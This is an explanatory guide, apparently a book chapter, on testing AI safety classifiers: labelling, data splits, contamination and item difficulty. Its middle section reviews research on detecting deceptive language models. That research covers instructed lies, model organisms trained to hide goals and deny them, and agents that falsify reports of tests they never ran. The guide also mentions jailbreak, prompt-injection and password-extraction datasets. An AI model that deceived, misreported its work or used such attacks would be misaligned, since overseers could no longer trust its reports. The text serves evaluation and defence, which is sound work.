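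The tester should keep the original labels as well as the final ones. Disagreements that cluster around one rule usually mean that the rule is unclear, and it is better to rewrite the rule and relabel the affected items than to settle each disagreement separately. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) describes a study that used a language model to label deceptive answers. Luikham hand-labelled 120 answers to check the model. The two agreed on 85% of them about whether the answer contained a fabrication and on 82% about whether it left something out. Some of the disagreements arose because the model called an answer incomplete if any known fact was missing, while Luikham required only the facts that the user needed. Adding a sentence about this to the instructions might have settled many of these cases.

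How good 82% agreement is depends on the mix of items. Two people who each label a random 10% of items as harmful will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Luikham chose answers with a wide range of deception scores, so chance agreement was probably lower and the result more impressive than with randomly chosen answers.

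Even a few wrong labels can ruin a test of a very low false positive rate. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 items labelled acceptable are really harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those. Its measured false positive rate will be at least 0.18%, so it will exceed a 0.1% limit even if it never flags a truly acceptable item.

When rechecking labels, the tester should include every item the classifier seems to have got wrong and a random sample of those it seems to have got right. Rechecking only the apparent errors favours the classifier, because corrections can then only lower its error count. The tester should also hide the classifier's verdicts from whoever does the checking.

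### Judging a classifier by somebody else's policy

A classifier can do badly on correctly labelled items because its developer built it for a different policy. Kang and colleagues ran 19 guardrails on items from eight domains. The table shows the recall of four of these guardrails on some parts of the collection.

| Classifier | Social media messages | EU AI Act | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
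| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 54.8% | 3.8% | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 72.4% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 90.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Llama Guard 4's F1 score falls from 62.1 on social media messages to 5.3 on the EU AI Act. Two other classifiers catch more than 70% of the Act's items, so the items can be detected. A more likely explanation for the low score is that the Act forbids things, such as certain uses of social scoring, that a general content filter isn't built to look for. Azure Content Safety catches almost nothing outside social media, but that is little evidence of how well it does the job Microsoft designed it for.

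Kang and colleagues can't show how much of each drop comes from the policy, because the domains also differ in style and subject. The accuracy of the labels depends on whether the language models that wrote the items followed their instructions. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells guardrails and so has an interest in showing that existing ones fall short.

A cleaner comparison would keep the items fixed and change only the labels. Suppose 100 messages in a test set are harmful under the developer's policy, and a customer's stricter policy forbids another 50. A classifier that follows the developer's policy perfectly has a recall of 100% under the developer's labels and 67% under the customer's. The customer needs to know the lower figure before buying, but the developer can't raise it by fixing mistakes, because the classifier makes none under the developer's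 policy. Testers should report both figures where they can.

### Why disputed items should stay in

Deleting test items that labellers can't agree on raises almost any classifier's score, because those items tend to be borderline and classifiers make more mistakes on borderline items too. Weaker classifiers usually gain the most.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful items. Labellers disagreed about 100 of them, and an adjudicator decided those labels. Classifiers A and B each catch 95% of the 900 undisputed items. Of the 100 disputed items, A catches 60 and B catches 85.

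| | All 1,000 items | Disputed items deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of A | 91.5% | 95% |
| Recall of B | 94.0% | 95% |

Deleting the disputed items makes both classifiers look better than they are and hides the difference between them. Real users also send the kinds of borderline messages that labellers found difficult.

The tester can keep disputed items as a separate stratum (a defined part of the test set) and report the score with and without them. If even the adjudicator can't decide, the tester can calculate the score twice, once with the undecided items labelled harmful and once with them labelled acceptable. A wide gap between the two results means the policy is too vague to support a precise claim. The tester can legitimately delete some items, such as garbled text or duplicates, as long as they set the rule before seeing any scores and report how many items they removed.

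### Test data for detectors of lying

Everything so far assumes that an informed person can read an item and say whether it is harmful. With deception by AI systems, reading the text is often not enough. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector of this, a tester needs examples that are definitely strategic deception and others that are definitely honest. The researchers argue that nobody yet has enough such examples.

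False statements are hard to label as deception because they may be only a reflex. Developers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but it may do so without anything like a plan to mislead her. To tell the difference, a tester would have to vary what the listener already believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A model with such a plan would have reason to stop if the listener already knew the truth.

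Role-play also makes answers hard to label. MASK, a public test of honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House and the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, including a description of its own posture. The answer is dishonest by MASK's rules, but it could equally be fiction that the model wrote on request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it very often answered that the person was an AI researcher. The question itself may have led the model to suspect this, as they acknowledge about a similar experiment.

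Models' behaviour suggests that a prompt can also change what they believe. The same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, and a detector would be right not to flag it.

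### Lies on instruction

The easiest way to collect false statements is to instruct a model to make them. Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying answers from several language models, includes a set in which the model's instructions tell it to deceive the user about simple facts. An answer counts as a lie if it misstates a fact that the model otherwise gets right. Other sets cover lies that nobody directly asked for, such as when a model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful purpose.

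Detectors trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell perform poorly on other kinds of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on instructed lies for four language models. With the most data and the fullest access to the models' internals, the average AUC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often made the results on other kinds slightly worse. They suggest that the probes learn something specific to the training lies, perhaps traces of the instruction to lie.

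In one set, a model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question under pressure from a harmful request. The probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on this set, and bad labels may be part of the reason. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this kind of prompt on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan, which is hardly an attempt to deceive. Liars' Bench has since changed the prompts, but a later study from the UK's AI Security Institute still found errors in the labels of its harm-pressure data.

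Luikham got better results with Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUC of 0.918 on uninstructed deception, which the scenario encouraged but did not order. Probes trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. This suggests that testers should collect uninstructed lies where they can, because high scores on instructed ones are easy to get. But when the probes also had to identify the kind of deception, those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications. The experiment covers one model, and another language model wrote all the scenarios, so the two kinds of deception may resemble each other more than they would in real use.

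A test set should contain several types of deception and label them separately. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best single probe for all types improved the AUC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probe for each type after seeing the results.

### Models trained to lie

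Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden goal or secret and to deny it. They call these models "model organisms", after the lab animals biologists study. The tester knows what the model is supposed to be hiding, which seems to solve the labelling problem.

A false statement from a model trained to make it can be labelled a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?*, a study from the AI Security Institute, that a model trained to say the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. They examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

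They therefore built 13 new models and checked the beliefs in each model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. One was trained to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did so. The test also includes control questions that the model should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age. These work as near misses, because a detector that reacts to any question about personal details will raise false alarms on them.

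The detectors that read activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest answers that pass) between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. On the new model organisms, their median was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on these organisms. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they had selected organisms whose beliefs show up in the chain of thought.

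The same bias affects any test that uses one detector to choose items for another. In one experiment, *Telling FIBS* (2026) keeps only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flags and the honest denials that it doesn't. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes the lies that leave no trace in the written reasoning, which are the ones a probe would be most useful for catching. Good results on the remaining items are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would do on the excluded ones.

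Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Testers can therefore only use lies that someone has a way to detect.

### The case for using substitutes anyway

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple lies will work on strategic deception. They don't claim that these detectors will fail. They call MASK and Liars' Bench highly valuable, and much of their analysis came from studying the flaws in those collections.

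The substitutes are good enough for comparing two detectors, or for showing that a detector stops working when the reason for lying changes. But a detector of strategic deception might correctly ignore a false statement that a model organism was trained to make by reflex, so failure on a model organism counts against the detector only if there is good evidence that the organism is lying.

What the tester has to prove depends largely on what they want to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support confident statements about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among several for catching bad behaviour. The strong hope requires the tester to prove what the model believed each time it lied, and the results so far are discouraging. For the weak hope, it may be enough to show that the model did something forbidden. For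 example, a tester can check an agent's logs to see whether it reported a test that it never ran, without settling what it believed.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini agents at work, some of which a judge had marked as containing falsification. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the marked records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. The activations came from replaying the records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the probe was reading a model that had been shown the falsification, not the one that committed it. That may be enough to catch a false report, but it can't show that the probe detects an intention to deceive.

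## Splitting the data so that the test measures generalisation

Once the items have labels, the tester has to decide which ones to use for training the classifier. Most developers hold back a random part of the data for testing. This gives a reliable estimate of performance on more data from the same sources. But people will use the classifier on text from sources missing from the dataset, and a random split can't measure performance on that text because every source in the test data also appears in the training data.

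Suppose a tester combines jailbreaks from a web forum with harmless office e-mails. The e-mails all begin with a subject line and the jailbreaks don't. A classifier can separate the two perfectly by checking for a subject line, and it will do just as well on the held-out data, where the e-mails have subject lines too. In use, it will let through any jailbreak pasted into an e-mail. Real datasets contain many shortcuts like this.

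### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes the shortcut by testing only on sources that the classifier has never seen. It works as follows:

1. Record which dataset each item came from, and merge datasets that are really one source.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train the classifier on all the others. Use validation data from those others to choose the threshold and any other settings.
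4. Test the classifier on the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat with a newly trained classifier until each dataset has had its turn.
6. Report the result for each dataset as well as the combined result.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity applied this procedure to linear probes, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. Fomin first ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when one dataset was left out at a time. For three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

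Six of the datasets come with official test splits, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on a source when that source was included in the training data with its accuracy when the source was left out.

| Dataset | Source seen in training | Source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
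| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (business e-mails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps between them are approximate. The Enron e-mails are all harmless, so any error on them is a false positive, and the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

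The combined figure poorly predicts how well a probe will do on any particular new source. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of plainly harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when each was left out. On InjecAgent, which contains attacks hidden in software tool output, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the probe for a small Qwen model caught none.

The combined AUC also needs careful interpretation, because it ranks scores from many separately trained classifiers against one another. If the probe trained without Enron gives generally higher scores than the one trained without Mosscap, the combined ranking gets worse even if each probe scores consistently. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely across left-out datasets, so this may explain some of the 8.4-point drop.

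### Datasets that hold only one class

Fomin merged two sets of password attacks that shared a system prompt, leaving 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For those eleven, identifying the dataset is enough to determine the label, so one could suspect that these single-label datasets account for the whole gap.

Fomin checked whether the gap depends on single-class test datasets by calculating it on mixed datasets only. The gap was 12.5 points on five of them. Including the sixth, BIPIA, raises it to 41.1 points, but BIPIA is 95% malicious and so almost single-class itself. The gap therefore persists without single-class test datasets. Such datasets may still do harm in training, since Fomin traced most of the shortcuts in the Llama probe to them.

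Seven standard remedies made little difference or made things worse. The best improved the leave-one-out result by 0.7 points. Training a second model to predict the dataset, and penalising the classifier whenever the prediction is right, improved the result by 0.4 points. Giving small datasets more weight lowered it. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lowered the result by 1.75 points overall, raising it by 21.4 points on one set of e-mail attacks but lowering it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with the signals of harm, so removing them damages the signals of harm too. Fomin didn't tune the remedies exhaustively, so they may work better with more tuning.

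The cause of the gap is less clear than its size. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts found among the 50 most important features of one Llama classifier, the combined AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

### What to leave out

Leaving out one dataset is too easy a test when a closely related dataset stays in the training data. When AdvBench and HarmBench were left out one at a time, the Llama probe caught about 71% of their prompts. When all plainly harmful requests were left out together, it caught about 45%. Many items in public datasets are copied from other public datasets, so a tester should check where each dataset's items came from before treating it as a separate source.

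The tester should choose which data to hold out based on the claim being tested. For a claim about customers who haven't signed up yet, the tester should hold out all the data from some customers, and for a claim about new jailbreak techniques, all the examples of some techniques. Items made from the same template or harmful request should be on the same side of the split. For example, the jailbreak set in the Gemini tests repeats each request with many different jailbreaks, so a random split would have put most requests on both sides.

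Choosing settings by their leave-one-out score inflates that score. Fomin did this to a small extent by using the scores to choose which layer to read in the other three language models. A stricter design would choose the layer using only the training datasets in each split.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a new classifier in every round, so it measures a method of building classifiers. Somebody who buys a finished classifier can't retrain it this way and therefore needs test items that its developer didn't use. They also have to find out whether the developer used the items they have.

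### Looking for test items in the training data

When the training data are available, the simplest check is to search them for each test item. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, did this for a Polish safety classifier they built at the company Billennium. They converted everything to lower case, ignored differences in spacing and looked for exact matches. The training pool contained 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a carefully labelled public benchmark that had seemed the ideal test, and 765 of the 900 items in its adversarial version. The team had added both as ordinary training sources and had not noticed the overlap.

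The classifier detected unsafe text in PL-Guard with an F1 score of 0.997, but Górski and colleagues excluded that result after an audit. They also removed 149 of 1,000 items from a cyberbullying benchmark and 461 of 24,000 from a set of moderated social media posts. On the four benchmarks that remained, F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67. Memorisation probably explains only part of the difference, because those benchmarks also use different definitions of harm.

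Exact matching misses a copy that differs by a single word. The cyberbullying benchmark comes from a larger corpus that was also a training source, so the 851 items that remained may include near copies of training items, as the team acknowledges.

To find near copies, a tester can compare short runs of words. Take these two requests:

> how do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door

> how can I pick the lock on my neighbour's back door

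The first request contains eight runs of three consecutive words and the second contains nine. Five runs appear in both, which leaves twelve different runs in all, so the overlap (the Jaccard similarity) is 5/12, or 0.42. Unrelated requests usually score close to zero. The tester picks a cut-off, such as 0.4, and reads a sample of pairs that score above and below it to see whether the cut-off makes sense.

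A paraphrase or translation may share no run of words with the original. The tester can look for these using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. An audit with embeddings in *When Benchmarks Lie* found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless prompts, had exact copies in another dataset. Such copies make even leave-one-dataset-out testing slightly too easy.

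Both methods will also pick out near misses, such as the two laptop questions. Deleting one of the pair would spoil the test, so it is better to keep both and put them on the same side of the split.

The team's main benchmark, Gadzi Język, also influenced Baszta in a way that text matching can't detect. None of its 520 adversarial prompts is in the training pool, but Górski and colleagues noticed that they read as commands and generated several hundred training prompts in the same style. Without any synthetic data, the average F1 over the five harm categories fell from 0.633 to 0.472. It is sensible to train a classifier on the style it will meet, but its score on a benchmark in that style then can't show how it handles styles it wasn't trained on. The differences between versions of Baszta on Gadzi Język mostly disappeared on the four other benchmarks.

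### Inferring contamination from scores

Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders often try to infer contamination from a classifier's scores. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested protectai-v2, an open detector of prompt attacks. Its F1 score was 1.000 on 50 items that were generated by a language model and overlap with public data, but 0.000 on 200 requests from JailbreakBench. The researchers, most of whom work for the company behind a competing detector, take this as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorised known attacks.

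A more likely explanation is that protectai-v2 detects attempts to trick a model, not harmful requests in general. The 50 items cover prompt injections and jailbreaks, while the harmful half of the JailbreakBench set consists of requests without jailbreaks. Fomin tested the same detector and found that it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but 0% of plainly harmful requests.

The F1 of zero is also odd because Neves and colleagues describe it as the detector's best over all thresholds. On a set that is half harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so the best value can't be lower than that.

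Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on public prompts, including JailbreakBench, and on 145 prompts written for the study. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause, meaning that the guardrail may have memorised public prompts during training.

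The public and new sets differ in their mix of harmful and acceptable prompts, which affects accuracy. The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total of 1,445. The other counts in the paper fit if Young left out the 100 acceptable prompts from JailbreakBench. In that case, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were acceptable, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that rarely flags anything would be much more accurate on the public set even if it had memorised none of the prompts.

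Recall doesn't have this problem. Young doesn't report it for each set, but the published accuracies determine it to within a few points. The table gives ranges because the paper doesn't give each guardrail's results on the 10 acceptable new prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
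| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points on the new set, but its recall hardly changed. The shortage of acceptable prompts in that set explains nearly all of its apparent failure to generalise. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall fell sharply, so its gap between the two sets needs another explanation.

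Contamination is one possible explanation, but the new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Young's example of a public prompt asks for a script that takes over people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the example of a new one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A guardrail trained on neither prompt would probably catch the first more easily. Another new prompt asks which security measures protect against social engineering, a question many policies would allow. The labellers agreed closely on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89), but they may have applied a stricter policy than Qwen3Guard's developers intended.

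Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination, but still recommends that testers make generalisation their main measure. The size of the gap would be a bad measure of generalisation, because a guardrail that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Recall and the false positive rate on the new prompts are more useful, whatever the classifier scored on the old ones.

### Replicas matched for difficulty

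A classifier can score lower on new test items than on old ones because it had already seen the old ones or because the new ones are harder. To separate these causes, a tester can build a replica, which is a new test set made by the same procedure as the old one and matched to it in difficulty. If the match is good, the main remaining explanation for a lower score is that the classifier had seen the old items.

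The best-known attempt is ImageNetV2, a replica of the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered new photographs from the same website as the original team and had crowd workers check them in much the same way. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. If developers had been fitting their classifiers to the old test set, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, and they didn't. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder to classify.

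The researchers who built the ImageNet replica tried to make it as hard as the original by matching the photographs on how many workers thought the label fitted. But only a few workers judged each photograph, so some unclear ones got high marks by luck and went into the replica. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The same could easily happen with a replica of a safety test set if the tester matched items on the votes of three labellers.

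In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k to replicate GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write over a thousand new problems without help from language models, and matched the two sets on the share of people who could solve the problems, the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Some language models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest showed almost no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had memorised some of it.

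Only some models scored lower on GSM1k, which is stronger evidence of memorisation than a drop in every model would be. A tester can set up a similar comparison by including a classifier that can't have seen the old items, such as one trained before they were published. Suppose that this older classifier's recall falls from 85% on the old items to 75% on the replica, while the recall of a classifier suspected of contamination falls from 92% to 70%. The older classifier's 10-point drop estimates how much harder the replica is. The suspected classifier's drop is 12 points larger, and contamination or some similar fit to the old set could explain the difference. This calculation is rough because harder items may not lower every classifier's recall by the same amount. Item response theory, which the next section explains, offers a better way to compare difficulty.

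A replica of a safety test set should keep the original policy, kinds of source and style of request. Young's new prompts deliberately changed the style. Testers can use them to find a guardrail's weaknesses, but not to explain why it has those weaknesses.

### Splitting by time

Attackers invent new methods and users find new things to ask, so a classifier in use receives kinds of input that did not exist when it was trained. A random split does not reproduce this, because it lets the classifier train on items that are newer than the ones it is tested on.

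Researchers in malware detection ran into this problem earlier. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, examined detectors of malicious Android apps on about 129,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. Detectors that scored well in random splits did much worse when the test apps were newer than the training apps. The researchers proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
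- The harmful and acceptable items in each test period must come from that same period.
- The share of harmful items in the test data must be realistic.

The second rule is easy to break with safety classifiers. If the jailbreaks date from 2023 and the harmless prompts come from this year's logs, a classifier can score well by recognising the names of old AI models. The third rule matters for precision and F1, but not for recall or the false positive rate.

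TESSERACT also divides the test data into successive periods, often months, to show how performance changes as the detector ages. The area under time summarises the curve. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods, it is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ ( f(k) + f(k + 1) ) / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

A classifier whose recall in four successive quarters is 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% has the same average recall as one that stays at 70% throughout. A developer who retrains every quarter would want the first, and one who ships a filter inside a product and rarely updates it would want the second, so the tester should publish the recall for each quarter.

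Dating the items can be difficult because a jailbreak may circulate for months before anyone puts it in a dataset. The language model underneath a classifier also has its own training cut-off. If developers train a probe on prompts from before January, but the underlying language model learned from web pages up to June, attacks from the spring aren't really new to the system. The tester should count from the latest date on which any part of the system could have learned something. Once the classifier is in use, monitoring live traffic can extend the curve.

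### What hidden data do to rankings

A buyer choosing between classifiers may not mind if all the scores are too high, provided the best classifier still ranks first. Deepfake detection competitions test whether the ranking holds, because organisers score the same entries on a public test set and a hidden one.

The Deepfake Detection Challenge ended in 2020 with over 35,000 entries from 2,114 participants. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) explains that the organisers assigned each person filmed to only one of the training, validation, public test and private test sets, so a detector couldn't do well on the tests by memorising faces from the training set. Participants saw their public test results on a leaderboard, but not their results on the 10,000 private videos.

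Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate. The best model on the private test was 65.18% accurate, and had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The models that placed second to fifth on the private test had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard.

Those two accuracies come from different models, and the organisers had deliberately made the private test harder by including internet videos and forms of distortion that the public test lacked. The drop therefore doesn't measure how closely participants had fitted their models to the public test. The changes in rank are also less dramatic than they look, because the scores were so close that a tiny change could move an entry many places. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and for which lower is better.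 The winner scored 0.42798 and the runner-up 0.42842, while answering 50% for every video would score 0.693.

The 2025 DeepID challenge, on forged identity documents, had fewer teams and larger differences. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues describe it in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*. The organisers gave participants invented cards from the FantasyID dataset to train on, then tested the entries on other FantasyID cards and on 20,000 images of real identity documents, which the participants never saw. The table gives F1 scores for the top four teams and the organisers' baseline.

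| Team | FantasyID cards | Real documents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

UAM-Biometrics did better than everyone on the real documents, which are all a bank would care about, but worse than the baseline on the invented cards. Sunlight won because the organisers gave the invented cards a weight of 0.3. Incode would have won with a weight of 0.2, and UAM-Biometrics would have won with 0.1.

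The genuine images among the training cards had lighter JPEG compression than the forged ones, so a classifier could separate them by compression alone. Sunlight noticed this and varied the compression during training, but its score still dropped sharply on the real documents. Some of the reversal may also come from the choice of threshold. Korshunov and colleagues calculated F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and found that every method except Sunlight's would have needed a different threshold to do well on the invented cards.

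Rankings change less when the hidden data are similar to the public data. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, scored the top seven teams on a private set that used the same source of faces as the public set but added one more forgery method and two more kinds of image damage. The leader on the public set fell to third and its AUC dropped from 0.923 to 0.869, but the teams from fourth to seventh kept their places. The organisers took this as a sign that nobody had tuned a detector to the public test. The result is weak evidence of which detector would do best on video from another source, so a buyer who needs to know that has to test on such video.

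## Measuring how difficult the test items are

A matched replica of a test set is only useful if the tester can check that the two sets are equally hard. A single score is also hard to interpret unless the tester knows how difficult the items are. For example, a recall of 95% is unimpressive if matching against a list of forbidden words reaches 93% on the same items. Difficulty measures also help testers choose items, because an item that every classifier labels correctly can't show which classifier is better. The owner of a confidential test set can use these measures to describe the items without showing any.

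### Ways to measure difficulty

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of reference classifiers that get it wrong. The owner of a confidential test set can run openly available classifiers on it in-house and count the errors on each item. But an item with a wrong label will look extremely hard, because good classifiers will all disagree with the label. An item will also look extremely hard if it breaks the tester's policy but not the policies the reference classifiers follow, as with the EU AI Act items that Llama Guard 4 mostly missed.

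A tester who has kept the original labels can instead measure difficulty by how much the labellers disagreed. This shows how hard an item is for people, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a classifier. Anyone who finds the harmful request in one of the very long Gemini prompts can label it, yet the linear probe missed nearly all of those attacks. Three labellers are also too few to measure disagreement on a single item. If a fifth of all qualified labellers would call an item acceptable and the rest harmful, three labellers picked at random will all agree 52% of the time.

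Other measures come from training a model. In dataset cartography, the tester trains a classifier in several passes over the data and, after each pass, notes the probability the classifier gives to each item's recorded label. If the probability is high throughout, the item is easy. If it swings up and down, the item is ambiguous, and if it stays low, the item is either hard or mislabelled. Because the classifier is trained on the items, it may memorise them, so a tester who applies the method to a held-out test set has to guard the classifier as carefully as the items.

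Prediction depth applies to neural networks, which process text in successive layers. At each layer, the tester finds the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the item's and takes a vote of their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. Easy items have a low prediction depth, but so do items that the network confidently gets wrong, because the measure ignores the item's true label.

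V-usable information measures how much an item's text helps a particular family of models, V, to predict its label. The tester trains one model on texts and labels and another on labels alone, then compares the probabilities they give to the item's label:

information in bits = log₂ p(label, given the text) − log₂ p(label, without the text)

On a test set that is half harmful, the model that doesn't see the text gives every label a probability of 50%. If the model that sees the text gives a harmful item's label 90%, the text provides 0.85 bits of information about the label. If it gives that label 10%, the figure is −2.3 bits, so either the text is misleading or the label is wrong. The result also depends on the base rate. If only 7% of the items were harmful, the same 90% would give 3.7 bits, though the item would be no easier to read.

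For attacks, the tester can record how many attempts or hours it took to produce an item that evades a classifier, which is close to what a defender wants to know. But an item that took 200 attempts against one filter may get past another on the first try, and a more skilled attacker might have needed only 20. The tester also has to record the requests that attackers gave up on, because the remaining requests will be those that were easiest to disguise.

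| Measure | What the tester needs | What can pass for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reference classifiers that fail | Verdicts from several classifiers | Wrong labels, a different policy |
| Labeller disagreement | Several independent labels per item | A vague policy, careless labellers |
| Dataset cartography | A model trained on the items | Wrong labels |
| Prediction depth | A network's internals and labelled training examples | The network's design |
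| V-usable information | Two trained models and their probabilities | Wrong labels, a low information value from a common class |
| Evasion effort | Attackers and a classifier to attack | Unskilled attackers, one classifier's strengths |

A shortcut, such as the subject lines on harmless e-mails, can make an item look easy on any measure that uses a model. Reference classifiers are the practical choice for most confidential test sets because they need no extra labelling, training or attackers.

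### The item response model

Counting how many reference classifiers fail an item gives every classifier equal weight. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, also accounts for which test-takers fail. It estimates an ability θ for each test-taker, here a classifier, and a difficulty b and discrimination a for each item.

The two-parameter model starts from the odds of a correct answer, P/(1 − P), and assumes that their logarithm rises in a straight line with ability:

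ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a(θ − b)

Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When θ equals b, the log-odds are zero and P is 50%, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance. The discrimination determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

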